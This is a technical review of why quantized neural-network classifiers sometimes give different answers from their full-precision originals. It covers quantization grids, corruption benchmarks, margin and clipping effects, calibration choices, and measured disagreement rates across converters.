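# Which input changes make quantized neural networks disagree with their full-precision originals

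## Quantization, input mutations and what counts as a disagreement

A neural network's weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, stay fixed after training. Its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, change with every input. Training usually stores both as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, most often as 8-bit integers, so that the network fits and runs on a phone, a drone or a household appliance. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a guide from the chip maker Qualcomm, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

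Quantization turns the full-precision model, also called the original, into the quantized model. The two usually give the same answer on ordinary test images. A disagreement is an input on which their top answers differ. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) usually found more disagreements on test images with noise, blur or fog.

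### From a real number to an 8-bit integer and back

An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. Quantization therefore lays a grid of 256 points over the range of numbers a network uses and moves each number to a point on the grid. In the most common scheme the points have equal spacing, and three settings define them. The scale, s, is the distance between neighbouring points. The zero point, z, is the integer that stands for real zero, so that zero survives the conversion exactly (networks pad the borders of images with zeros, and many activations are zero). The bit-width, b, sets the number of points, which is 2^b. In the notation of Nagel and colleagues, a real number x becomes the integer

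x_int = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

and that integer stands for the real value

x̂ = s × (x_int − z).

The clamp replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 2^b − 1 with 2^b − 1. With s = 0.01, z = 100 and b = 8, the grid runs from −1.00 to 1.55. Three sample numbers give the following results.

| Real number | Divided by s | Rounded, plus z | After the clamp | Converted back | Error |
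|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.237 | 23.7 | 124 | 124 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| −0.614 | −61.4 | 39 | 39 | −0.61 | 0.004 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 310 | 255 | 1.55 | −0.55 |

The first two numbers have only a rounding error, which is at most half a step, or 0.005. The third lies outside the grid, so clipping moves it to the edge, creating an error more than a hundred times the largest possible rounding error.

A wider grid would avoid the clipping but increase the rounding error, because the same 256 points would lie further apart. To fit a single activation of 50, the grid must stretch from −1 to 50, which raises the scale to 0.2, so 0.237 is rounded to 0.2.

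Quantization conventions differ between tools, which matters when comparing papers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* covers LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, the software that runs many models on Android phones. It uses signed integers, from −128 to 127 for activations and from −127 to 127 for weights, and fixes the zero point of the weights at 0. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of quantized image classifiers, subtracts the zero point where the Qualcomm guide adds it. Apple's CoreML can also group the weights into clusters and store a lookup table, in which case the quantized values need not be evenly spaced.

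Bit width doesn't fully describe a quantized model, because accuracy also depends on how many numbers share one scale. A converter can use a single scale for all of a layer's weights (per-tensor) or a separate one for each output channel (per-channel). Nagel and colleagues quantized MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, to 8 bits both ways. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 71.72% at full precision, 70.65% with per-channel scales and 0.12% with per-tensor scales, which is about what guessing would give. The network's channels have weights of very different sizes, so a single scale didn't suit them all. Rescaling the layers before quantization raised the per-tensor accuracy to 69.91%, and also adjusting the layers' biases raised it to 70.92%.

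### Which numbers, how many bits, and when

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in fewer bits and leaves the activations in floating point. The errors in the weights are the same for every input. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the activations, and those rounding errors depend on the input. The abbreviation W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

A converter can read the range of the weights directly from a finished model, but activations exist only while the model runs. To choose their range, the converter feeds sample inputs through the model and records the values that appear, a step called calibration. Google's *Post-training quantization* suggests about 100 to 500 samples from the training or validation data, while Nagel and colleagues say 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are usually enough. The simplest rule uses the smallest and largest recorded values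 as the ends of the grid. Other rules accept some clipping in return for a finer step. The choice of rule hardly matters at 8 bits. With the weights of the classifier ResNet18 left at full precision, the simplest rule and the best alternative both gave 69.60% accuracy on ImageNet. At 4 bits, which leaves only 16 grid points, the same two rules gave 18.82% and 59.07%. Both kinds of rule take the range from the samples, so a range that suits clear photographs may not suit foggy ones.

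LiteRT also has a mode called "dynamic range" quantization, which needs no calibration. The weights become 8-bit integers at conversion, while the activations stay in floating point between operations. According to Google, the software converts the activations to 8 bits just before an operation that supports this, then back afterwards. Two "8-bit" models of the same network can therefore treat an unusual image differently if they use different modes.

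Converting a model to 16-bit floating point changes it much less than any of these. Each number keeps its own exponent, so the step between representable values shrinks for small numbers, and no shared scale is needed. Google reports that the conversion halves the model's size with minimal loss of accuracy. On a CPU, LiteRT by default expands the weights back to 32 bits before computing. Quantizing to 8-bit integers reduces accuracy somewhat more, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls further. Nagel and colleagues tested per-tensor quantization on five ImageNet classifiers, and none lost more than about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy at W8A8. At W4A8, the losses ranged from 0.9 to 4.2 points.

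All of those results come from post-training quantization, which converts a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training, so that the weights settle at values that still work after rounding. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error with respect to that weight, but rounding is a step function, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, rounds normally when the network computes its answer but treats the slope of the rounding as 1 when training calculates the weight adjustments. With this method, ResNet18 reached 68.32% accuracy with both weights and activations at 4 bits, compared with 59.07% for post-training quantization with only the activations at 4 bits. Quantization-aware training requires labelled data and a longer training run that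 is harder to tune.

Quantization-aware training also makes it unclear which network is "the original", because the extra training changes the weights before conversion. Hu and colleagues therefore compare each trained model with its own quantized version, whichever way they trained it. Comparing the quantized version with the network from before the extra training would mix the effects of rounding with those of that training.

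### Input mutations and the corruption benchmarks

An input mutation is a deliberate change to an input that should leave its correct label the same. For example, a photograph of a frog should still be labeled "frog" after fog is added. Most image mutations in this literature belong to six families.

Noise alters pixels individually. Impulse noise, for example, sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors in a camera might. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and motion blur mixes them along a line, as when the camera moves during the exposure. Weather effects such as fog lay a pattern over the scene and hide part of it. Changes in brightness and contrast affect the whole image. Brightening it raises the pixel values, and lowering the contrast brings them closer together. Geometric changes move the content without recolouring it, for instance by shifting a digit a few pixels to the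 left.

The last family is compression and resizing, which often alter images unintentionally. JPEG compression leaves faint block patterns. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel, while bilinear resizing averages several, so the results differ slightly. Xiao and colleagues include such differences as "systematic noises", using three image decoders and seven resizing modes. A model trained on images processed by one software library may well receive images processed by another on the device.

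To measure a model, researchers usually take mutations from three public test sets, where they are called corruptions, rather than invent their own. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) added a version for handwritten digits.

| Test set | Images | Corruptions | Severity levels |
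|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Photographs, 1,000 classes | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise; defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost, fog and brightness; contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG | 5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | The same 15, plus speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation | 5 |
| MNIST-C | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Shot and impulse noise; glass and motion blur; shear, scale, rotation and translation; brightness, fog, spatter, stripe, dotted line, zigzag and Canny edges | 1 |

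ImageNet-C also has the four additional types, as an extra set for tuning a method before testing it. Canny edges replaces a digit with its outline.

Several details affect how well results from these sets can be compared. The standard 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C don't include shifting or rotating the whole image, so a study that relies on them has no evidence on displacement. ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so its "Gaussian noise" images are also slightly compressed. Hu and colleagues count 16 types in MNIST-C because they include the unaltered images under the label "Identity". *RECAP* (2026), a paper on a different kind of digit classifier, uses the name "MNIST-C" for a different test set, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to digits at five severities.

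Corruption strength is harder to handle, because any ranking of corruptions partly reflects the strengths somebody picked. Mu and Gilmer set the severity of each corruption by hand, aiming for a level that hurts a model but leaves the digit readable to a person, and they judged readability by looking at the images. At the levels they chose, shot noise lowered the accuracy of a simple full-precision network from 99.22% to 98.26%, and translation lowered it to 56.33%. A smaller shift or heavier noise would have narrowed that gap, so the result doesn't show that translation is generally so much worse than noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich face the same difficulty with their five severity levels, and divide each model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, to make the corruptions more comparable.

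### Disagreement, accuracy change and robustness

A disagreement is an input to which the original and the quantized model give different top labels. This definition does not depend on the correct label, so disagreements can be counted on unlabelled images. The disagreement rate is the number of disagreements divided by the number of inputs. Accuracy change is the quantized model's accuracy minus the original's. Measuring it requires correct labels, and inputs that only the quantized model classifies correctly offset those that only the original does.

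An invented test of 100 inputs shows how far the two can come apart.

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both models classify 90 of 100 inputs correctly, so the accuracy change is zero. Quantization corrects five answers and makes five others wrong, so the models disagree on those ten inputs. They also disagree on any of the five inputs they both miss where they give different wrong labels, which can raise the count to 15. In general, the accuracy change is the number of newly right answers minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by the number of inputs. The disagreement rate is the number of newly right answers, newly wrong answers and inputs with two different wrong labels added together, divided by the number of inputs. It can therefore never be smaller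 than the size of the accuracy change, but it can be far larger.

Hu and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 to classify wildlife photographs, converted it to 16 bits with CoreML, and tested it on pictures from other camera traps. Accuracy was unchanged to two decimal places, but the original and quantized models gave different answers on 216 pictures. Someone who only needs the average accuracy can ignore these differences, but someone who tested the original on particular cases and then shipped the quantized model can no longer rely on all of those test results.

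Robustness is a third quantity, and it is measured on a single model. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, and perturbation robustness as the chance that a model keeps its own answer when the image changes slightly. They measure failures of perturbation robustness with a "flip probability". The term can be confusing because some papers on quantization also use "flip" for a disagreement, where two models answer the same image differently.

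Two models can have low robustness and still agree, for example when both classify a fogged 7 as a 1. Models can also be equally robust and disagree. Two models that each classify 90 of 100 foggy images correctly can differ on as many as 20 of them if their mistakes fall on different images.

The same distinction applies to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a particular model. Xiao and colleagues call an altered input x_adv adversarial for a model f if f(x_adv) differs from the correct label y and x_adv is within a small distance ε of the unaltered input x. The attacker typically uses f's gradients to find the most damaging direction. Corruptions such as fog are not tailored to any model.

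That definition involves only one model. An attack on the original may also fool the quantized model, since its weights are nearly the same, and if both give the same wrong label, there is no disagreement. The attack may also fail to transfer. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work by Bernhard and colleagues in which attacks transferred poorly to quantized models. If an attack fools the original but the quantized model stays correct, the two disagree, but only as a by-product of the attack. A search for disagreements needs a different condition, f(x′) ≠ q(x′), where q is the quantized model and x′ is the altered input. An input can meet that condition when only the quantized model is correct, and sometimes without being altered.

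## How an input change turns a small numerical error into a different answer

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. Suppose the original gives its highest score, z_a, to class a and its second highest, z_b, to class b. The quantized model computes almost the same scores, each with an error: z_a + e_a and z_b + e_b. Class b comes out ahead in the quantized model when z_b + e_b is greater than z_a + e_a, which rearranges to

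e_b − e_a > z_a − z_b.

The right-hand side is the original's margin, the lead of its top class over the runner-up. The left-hand side is the error difference, the amount by which the errors raise b's score relative to a's. Errors that move both scores equally cancel out, so a quantized model can compute rather inaccurate scores and still give the same answer. A third class can also overtake a if its own score and error satisfy the same rule in place of b's, but it starts further behind than b.

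Most classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order. The difference between two raw scores equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so the condition also holds for log-probabilities. For ordinary probabilities, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves a simpler rule that the two models agree if every class's probability changes by less than half the margin. If the original gives class a 0.60 and class b 0.30, changes smaller than 0.15 keep a above 0.45 and b below it. Larger changes don't always cause a disagreement, because both probabilities may move in the same direction.

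A mutation leaves the weights unchanged, but it can make a disagreement more likely by shrinking the margin, enlarging the error difference, or both.

### How errors reach the scores

Quantization errors start inside the network and pass through the remaining layers. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, write this down exactly for a simplified network of linear layers with quantized weights only. Let S be a layer's output in the original, S′ its output in the quantized model, W and W′ the original and quantized weights, and Δ = S − S′ the error. At layer ℓ,

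Δ_ℓ = W_ℓ Δ_(ℓ−1) + (W_ℓ − W′_ℓ) S′_(ℓ−1).

The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the second adds a new one. The weight errors, W − W′, are fixed, but the formula multiplies them by the activations entering the layer. A weight stored 0.004 too high shifts the layer's output by 0.004 when the incoming activation is 1, and by 0.02 when it is 5. The final error therefore depends on the image even if only the weights are quantized.

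Rounding the activations adds another error at each layer, and at 8 bits this error is probably larger than the one from rounding the weights. In search systems that rank documents by numerical similarity, *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that 8-bit activations added about as much error as 4-bit weights, and much more than 8-bit weights. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, report a similar imbalance for ViT-B, a transformer image classifier. Its average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 54.4% with 8-bit weights and activations, 54.1% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 47.3% with 4-bit weights and activations.

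Errors can also build up with depth. *The Rescue Effect* (2026) compared an 8-bit and a full-precision version of the image encoder in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The study divided the size of the error after each of the 12 blocks by the size of the change that block makes to the data. The ratio stayed below 10% through the early and middle blocks and reached 52% at block 11. However, the ratio includes the whole internal error, much of which may cancel when a classifier compares two scores.

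### A smaller margin with the same error

Suppose a full-precision model gives a sharp photograph of a frog a score of 6.0 for "frog" and 4.0 for "toad", a margin of 2.0, and quantization shifts that margin by 0.3 towards "toad". The quantized model still answers "frog", by 1.7. Blurring the photograph changes the full-precision scores to 4.6 and 4.4, a margin of 0.2. If quantization causes the same 0.3 shift, the quantized model now answers "toad", by 0.1, while the full-precision model still answers "frog".

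The direction of the error matters too. An error difference of −0.3 would have widened the blurred photograph's margin to 0.5, and both models would have answered "frog".

Stronger blur can also remove the disagreement. If it puts "toad" 2.0 ahead in the original, an error of 0.3 doesn't change the top answer, and both models give the same wrong one. A mutation therefore produces the most disagreements when it leaves many images close to a tie, which may happen at a lower severity than the one that causes the most errors in the original.

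*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) calculates the probability that the error changes the decision. It models the error as normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of the margin m. The probability is then Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.3, the probability is less than one in ten billion at a margin of 2.0 and about 25% at a margin of 0.2.

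The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score a language model's answers so a program can pick the better of two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin below 2σ. The paper calls the bell curve an idealization. The same build also generally makes the same error on the same input, so quantization errors aren't random. The formula describes a large set of inputs and can't predict whether quantization will change the answer for a particular photograph.

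A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) derived an upper limit on how often a low-precision version would give a different answer than the full-precision one. The limit grows with the square of the rounding step and shrinks with the square of an input's distance from the boundary.

### A larger error with the same margin

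Suppose the sample images used in calibration produced activations between 0 and 6 at some point in the network. An 8-bit grid over that range has a step of 6/255, or about 0.0235, so rounding changes an activation by at most about 0.012. If a brighter photograph then produces an activation of 7.5, the quantized model clips it to 6. The error is 1.5, more than 120 times the largest possible rounding error.

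The effect of clipping on the answer depends on the activation's weight in each score. If the weight is 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b, clipping lowers a's score by 0.60 and b's by 0.15. The error difference is 0.45, so b wins if a originally led by less than that. Rounding the same activation would have produced an error difference of at most 0.0035. If the weights were equal, clipping would not affect the comparison. It would also have no effect if the original network already capped activations at 6, as some mobile networks do.

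A clipped activation is usually one among thousands that are not clipped. In a network that removes moiré patterns from photographs, *QuantDemoire* (2025) clipped activations at the 99.9th percentile, and the convolution outputs changed by less than 0.01%. Clipping should matter mainly when a mutation pushes many activations out of range, or a few that have unusual influence on the scores.

This kind of clipping also requires a fixed range. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) distinguishes static quantization, which sets the range in advance, from dynamic quantization, which computes it for each input. In the example, a dynamic range would extend to 7.5, so nothing would be clipped, and the largest rounding error would rise only from 0.012 to 0.015. Dynamic quantization takes more computation, which is why static ranges are more common.

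An input change can also leave the quantization grid too wide for a layer's activations. If lower contrast halves the spread of the activations, they occupy half as many grid points. The step between points stays the same, so rounding errors stay the same size but double relative to the signal. The model's decision margin may also be smaller. Floating-point numbers avoid most of this loss of relative precision.

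### Hypotheses for noise, blur, brightness and displacement

These two routes suggest how the main kinds of image mutation might work. Each of the following is a hypothesis.

Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it weakens edges and can't create a pixel brighter or darker than those already there. Activations that respond to fine detail should shrink, so few values should be clipped. Blur should therefore cause disagreements almost entirely by reducing margins.

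Noise could make the quantized network disagree with the original in two ways. It hides the detail that separates similar classes, and it adds sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which edge-detecting filters respond to strongly. Impulse noise seems the most likely type to push early activations out of their calibrated range, because its pixels are extreme.

Brightening is probably the input change most likely to cause clipping, because it shifts values across the whole image while the object often stays easy to recognize. Pixels can't go beyond white, so any clipping would mostly occur in later layers. If this is right, brightening should cause more disagreement in models with static ranges than in those with dynamic ones. Lowering contrast should instead crowd activations onto fewer grid points.

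Shifting an image moves its pixel values without changing them. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a digit shifted to the left should produce roughly the same activations in a different place, and quantization errors should hardly grow. Disagreements would come from small margins between the top two scores, since the full-precision network may have been trained on few off-centre digits.

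### Measuring the two routes separately

Cha and colleagues measured both routes by running the original ViT-B and four quantized versions on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, first unaltered and then with each of the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. They recorded the original's margin, the size of the activation errors at 16 places in the last four blocks, and the share of activations clipped there. They also counted "harmful flips", which are images that the original classified correctly and the quantized model did not.

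| Version | Activation error, unaltered | Activation error, corrupted | Clipped, unaltered | Clipped, corrupted | Harmful flips, unaltered | Harmful flips, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 2,404 | 2,457 | 0.011% | 0.011% | 1.08% | 3.82% |
| W6A6 | 6,773 | 6,600 | 0.045% | 0.035% | 3.50% | 11.79% |
| W4A4 | 12,384 | 11,992 | 0.900% | 0.817% | 3.18% | 11.86% |
| W3A3 | 17,436 | 17,233 | 2.717% | 2.369% | 10.18% | 29.70% |

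The average margin fell from 3.78 to 2.05, while the activation errors changed by no more than about 3% and clipping did not increase. Harmful flips roughly tripled all the same. For these corruptions, taken together, the smaller margin explains the result much better than a larger error does. (The 4-bit and 6-bit rows look alike because the researchers used a different quantization method at 3 and 4 bits.)

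Harmful flips are only part of the disagreements. On the corrupted images, the W8A8 version was about 1.2 points less accurate than the original, but harmful flips occurred on 3.8% of the images. It must therefore have corrected the original on about 2.6%, so the two disagreed on at least 6.4%.

This experiment doesn't rule out the brightness hypothesis, because its figures are averages over 15 corruptions and an increase in clipping under brightness could be offset by decreases under blur and fog. The experiment also left out displacement. But the same study gives a reason to expect crowding more often than clipping. In the 6-bit version, corruption narrowed the spread of activations by at least 29% in a fifth of the channels, so each of those channels lost at least half a bit of resolution.

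### How well the margin predicts disagreements

If small margins cause most disagreements, the original's outputs alone should show which inputs are at risk. Hu and colleagues tested this with four measures of uncertainty:

- margin: the highest probability minus the second highest;
- least confidence: 1 minus the highest probability;
- entropy: −Σ p_i log p_i over all classes, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly;
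- Gini score: 1 − Σ p_i², another measure of spread.

For each test set and network, the researchers collected the inputs on which the original and at least one quantized version disagreed, and sampled an equal number on which the versions agreed. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 90% of these inputs to tell the two groups apart using one uncertainty score, and tested it on the rest. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen disagreement gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen agreement. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

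The table gives averages over the four ways in which they trained each image network.

| Network | Images | Entropy | Gini | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Handwritten digits | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| NiN | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
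| ResNet-50 | Wildlife | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | Wildlife | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The margin predicts disagreement best, as the condition would suggest. For example, one input might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another might have 0.50 for the top class and 0.05 for each of ten others. Least confidence is 0.5 for both. Entropy is higher for the second, but the network is far closer to changing its answer on the first, and only the margin reflects this. Two text networks scored 1.00 on the margin, but they had too few disagreements for that score to mean much.

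Disagreements made up half of each experimental sample but are a small minority in ordinary use. An alarm triggered by low margins would therefore flag many inputs on which the two networks agree, so these AUCs shouldn't be read as its accuracy.

Margin predicted disagreement least reliably for DenseNet-121, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.86 depending on how the researchers had trained the network. With standard training, the TensorFlow Lite 8-bit version lost 19 points of accuracy on ordinary test pictures and disagreed with the original on 2,830 of 8,154. When quantization causes errors this large, it can change an answer even if the margin is large.

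Hu and colleagues also counted disagreements where the original was almost certain, with a probability margin above 0.95. They found 226 on CIFAR-10, 9 on the wildlife pictures, 3 on the digits and none on film reviews, all from TensorFlow Lite 8-bit models. A probability margin of 0.95 corresponds to a raw-score margin of at least 3.7 (the logarithm of 0.975/0.025), so the errors in the two competing scores must have differed by more than that. Clipping or a badly chosen scale could produce such an error more easily than ordinary rounding, but the researchers did not identify the cause.

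Margins also help explain why unfamiliar data causes more disagreements. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a text model that picks one option from a list. Ranking decisions by margin separated changed from unchanged ones with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.99. The log-probability margin was below one for 4% of items similar to the training data, compared with 59% of items from public test sets. The paper attributes much of the extra disagreement on the public sets to this difference in margins.

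### Disagreements on unaltered images

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, provides the most detailed measurement of disagreements on unmutated inputs. Rane used four programs to convert five publicly available trained networks for use on devices or servers. The networks were the image classifiers MobileNetV3 Large, EfficientNet B0, ResNet-50 and DeiT tiny, and DistilBERT, which labels sentences as positive or negative. The programs were LiteRT, ExecuTorch (the PyTorch tool for phones), ONNX Runtime and Nvidia's TensorRT. The test inputs were 7,854 ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and 1,938 sentences.

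Rane first checked that the measurement created no disagreements. Every version of a network received the same numbers as input, and rerunning the original gave identical scores. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision matched the original's answer on every input. One of TensorRT's default settings reduces the precision of some calculations while keeping the 32-bit format, and that alone changed 9 of MobileNetV3's answers. With 16-bit floating point, TensorRT changed at most 0.33% of answers.

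The 8-bit versions behaved very differently from each other. The last column of the table compares two builds that differ only in the 256 images used for calibration.

| Network | Converter | Disagreements with the original | Accuracy change (points) | Disagreements between the two builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
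| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| DeiT tiny | ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 | 9.63% |
| MobileNetV3 | ONNX Runtime | 26.48% | −13.81 | 29.25% |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 | 76.17% |
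| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 | 12.29% |
| EfficientNet B0 | ONNX Runtime | 72.93% | −59.69 | 67.90% |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

Rane counted accuracy as preserved if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay within one percentage point of zero. Four of the image-model builds met this criterion: ResNet-50 from ONNX Runtime, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, and DeiT from LiteRT. They still disagreed with the original on 2.42% to 4.07% of the photographs. In the ONNX Runtime build of ResNet-50, quantization corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114, a net loss of 12 correct answers. That build disagreed with the original on about 320 photographs (4.07%), including roughly 100 where both models were wrong but gave different labels.

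In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "golden retriever" with a probability of 0.14, against 0.12 for "cocker spaniel". The LiteRT version labelled the same photograph "cocker spaniel" with a probability of 0.16, against 0.12 for "golden retriever".

Before the main runs, Rane registered three claims with numerical thresholds. One was that the original's margin would predict disagreements for every 8-bit image build with an AUC of at least 0.85. The claim held for ResNet-50 (0.90 to 0.97) and DeiT (0.92 to 0.96). On DeiT, 84% of the disagreements with the LiteRT version were on the 10% of photographs with the smallest margins. The claim failed on MobileNetV3 (0.68 to 0.92) and EfficientNet (0.63 to 0.84), where quantization had reduced accuracy far more. A version that changes 98% of the answers has to change confident ones too. DenseNet-121's weak result in the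 earlier study fits the same explanation.

Rane found the same division when comparing the converters with each other. On ResNet-50, the ExecuTorch and LiteRT versions changed their answers on the same photographs 31.8 times as often as chance would predict, and for every pair of converters the overlap was at least 6.8 times the chance level. On the two badly damaged networks, the overlap for some pairs was at or barely above chance. Small margins seem to make the same photographs vulnerable under different converters, as long as the errors stay small.

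DistilBERT had fewer disagreements. The dynamic-range versions from ExecuTorch and LiteRT kept its accuracy and changed 0.26% and 0.67% of the answers, respectively, but ONNX Runtime's static version lost 38 points of accuracy.

Rane also looked for the part of the network responsible for the disagreements, using the ONNX Runtime versions of the four image classifiers and up to 600 changed and 600 unchanged photographs for each. Rane returned one type of operation at a time to floating point and counted how many answers reverted to those of the full-precision original. Returning all operations repaired between 95.7% and 99.5% of the disagreements, so the method worked, but no single type repaired more than 61%.

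Drawing new calibration images also repairs some disagreements, so the effect of keeping one type of operation in floating point has to be compared with that baseline. On ResNet-50, keeping the additions that join its parallel branches in floating point repaired 61% of disagreements, against 41% for a new calibration sample. On EfficientNet, keeping convolutions in floating point repaired 49%, against 10%. On DeiT, keeping the most effective operation type in floating point repaired 55%, against 46%, so that type is hardly a cause. The test was exploratory, and keeping one operation in floating point sometimes created new disagreements. The results suggest that errors from many places add up, as expected from the layer-by-layer formula.

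Rane tested a check that needs only 200 inputs. Using only the original network, Rane selected the 200 inputs with the smallest margins from 2,000 training inputs, and flagged a converted version if it changed any of the 200 answers. The check flagged all 40 image versions and all 6 text versions that disagreed with the original on at least 0.5% of the main test inputs. It flagged none of the 35 32-bit conversions that had changed no answers. A random set of 200 inputs detected 95% of the image versions and 67% of the text versions. The low-margin set detected more, but with so few text versions the difference in detection is uncertain. Its advantage is clearer in the number of changes each set exposed. The LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of the 200 low-margin answers and 10 of the 200 random ones.

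The absence of false alarms is a weaker result than it sounds, because a version that changes nothing on 7,854 photographs will rarely change anything on 200 more. Rane also ran the phone software on desktop processors, could not run the Core ML versions, and used each converter's documented settings, which an expert might improve. Twenty classes are an easier test than the full 1,000, where Rane expects more disagreements.

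### How much the calibration images matter

The result in the last column of the table may be the biggest problem for ranking mutations. Two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet-50, made with the same settings but different calibration images, disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the test images, about as often as each disagreed with the original. Part of the apparent effect of 8-bit quantization therefore comes from which 256 images were used for calibration.

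Several experiments found surprisingly little harm from calibrating a quantized network on one kind of image and deploying it on another. Yu, Yang and Shi (2021), in *Is In-Domain Data Really Needed?*, calibrated networks for 10 tasks with 13 datasets, including X-ray, ultrasound and satellite images, and performance stayed largely stable. Performance was better when the calibration images produced patterns of correlated activations similar to those of the original data. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) also found its family of methods robust to calibration images from outside the usual ImageNet distribution.

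Some methods are much more sensitive to damaged calibration images. Houache and colleagues used calibration images to decide how many bits each layer of an image-denoising network should get, then set half the pixels in those images to zero. The quality of the denoised test images fell from 34.4 to 27.8 decibels with one existing method, but stayed at 34.4 with their own. Only the weights were quantized, so the result shows that bad calibration images can misdirect the allocation of bits, but it isn't evidence about clipped activations.

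Cha and colleagues left the quantized model unchanged and adjusted its activations instead. Just before rounding in the last four blocks, they moved each channel's average and spread part of the way back to the values seen in calibration. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 54.4% to 59.1% at 8 bits and from 28.4% to 35.3% at 3 bits. Making the same adjustment after rounding gave 58.0% at 8 bits and 28.0% at 3 bits. The gain at 3 bits therefore evidently depended on changing where the activations fell on the rounding grid, while most of the gain at 8 bits did not. Their complete method also raised the full-precision model's accuracy by 3.8 points, so not all of the benefit comes from undoing the effects of quantization.

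Yu and colleagues found stable overall performance, but that doesn't guarantee that individual answers stayed the same. None of these experiments tested calibration mismatch directly, which would mean calibrating one network on clear photographs and again on foggy ones, then counting how often each version disagrees with the full-precision original on each kind of image.

### The baseline for mutated images

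A quantized model that keeps its accuracy can still disagree with the original on 2% to 4% of unaltered photographs, so a raw count of disagreements on mutated photographs overstates the effect of the mutation. Suppose the two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 clear photographs, and on 60 after fog is added. If 25 photographs are in both groups, fog created 35 of the 60 disagreements and removed 15 of the original 40. The net increase of 20 understates the effect, because fog changed whether the models agreed on 50 photographs.

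The baseline has to come from the same photographs and the same build. Rane's percentages can't serve as the baseline for another study's fog results, because a collection with many similar dog breeds will have more small margins than one with cars and frogs. A search program also needs to check whether the two models already disagree on its seed inputs, or it may report a mutation as the cause of a disagreement that already existed.

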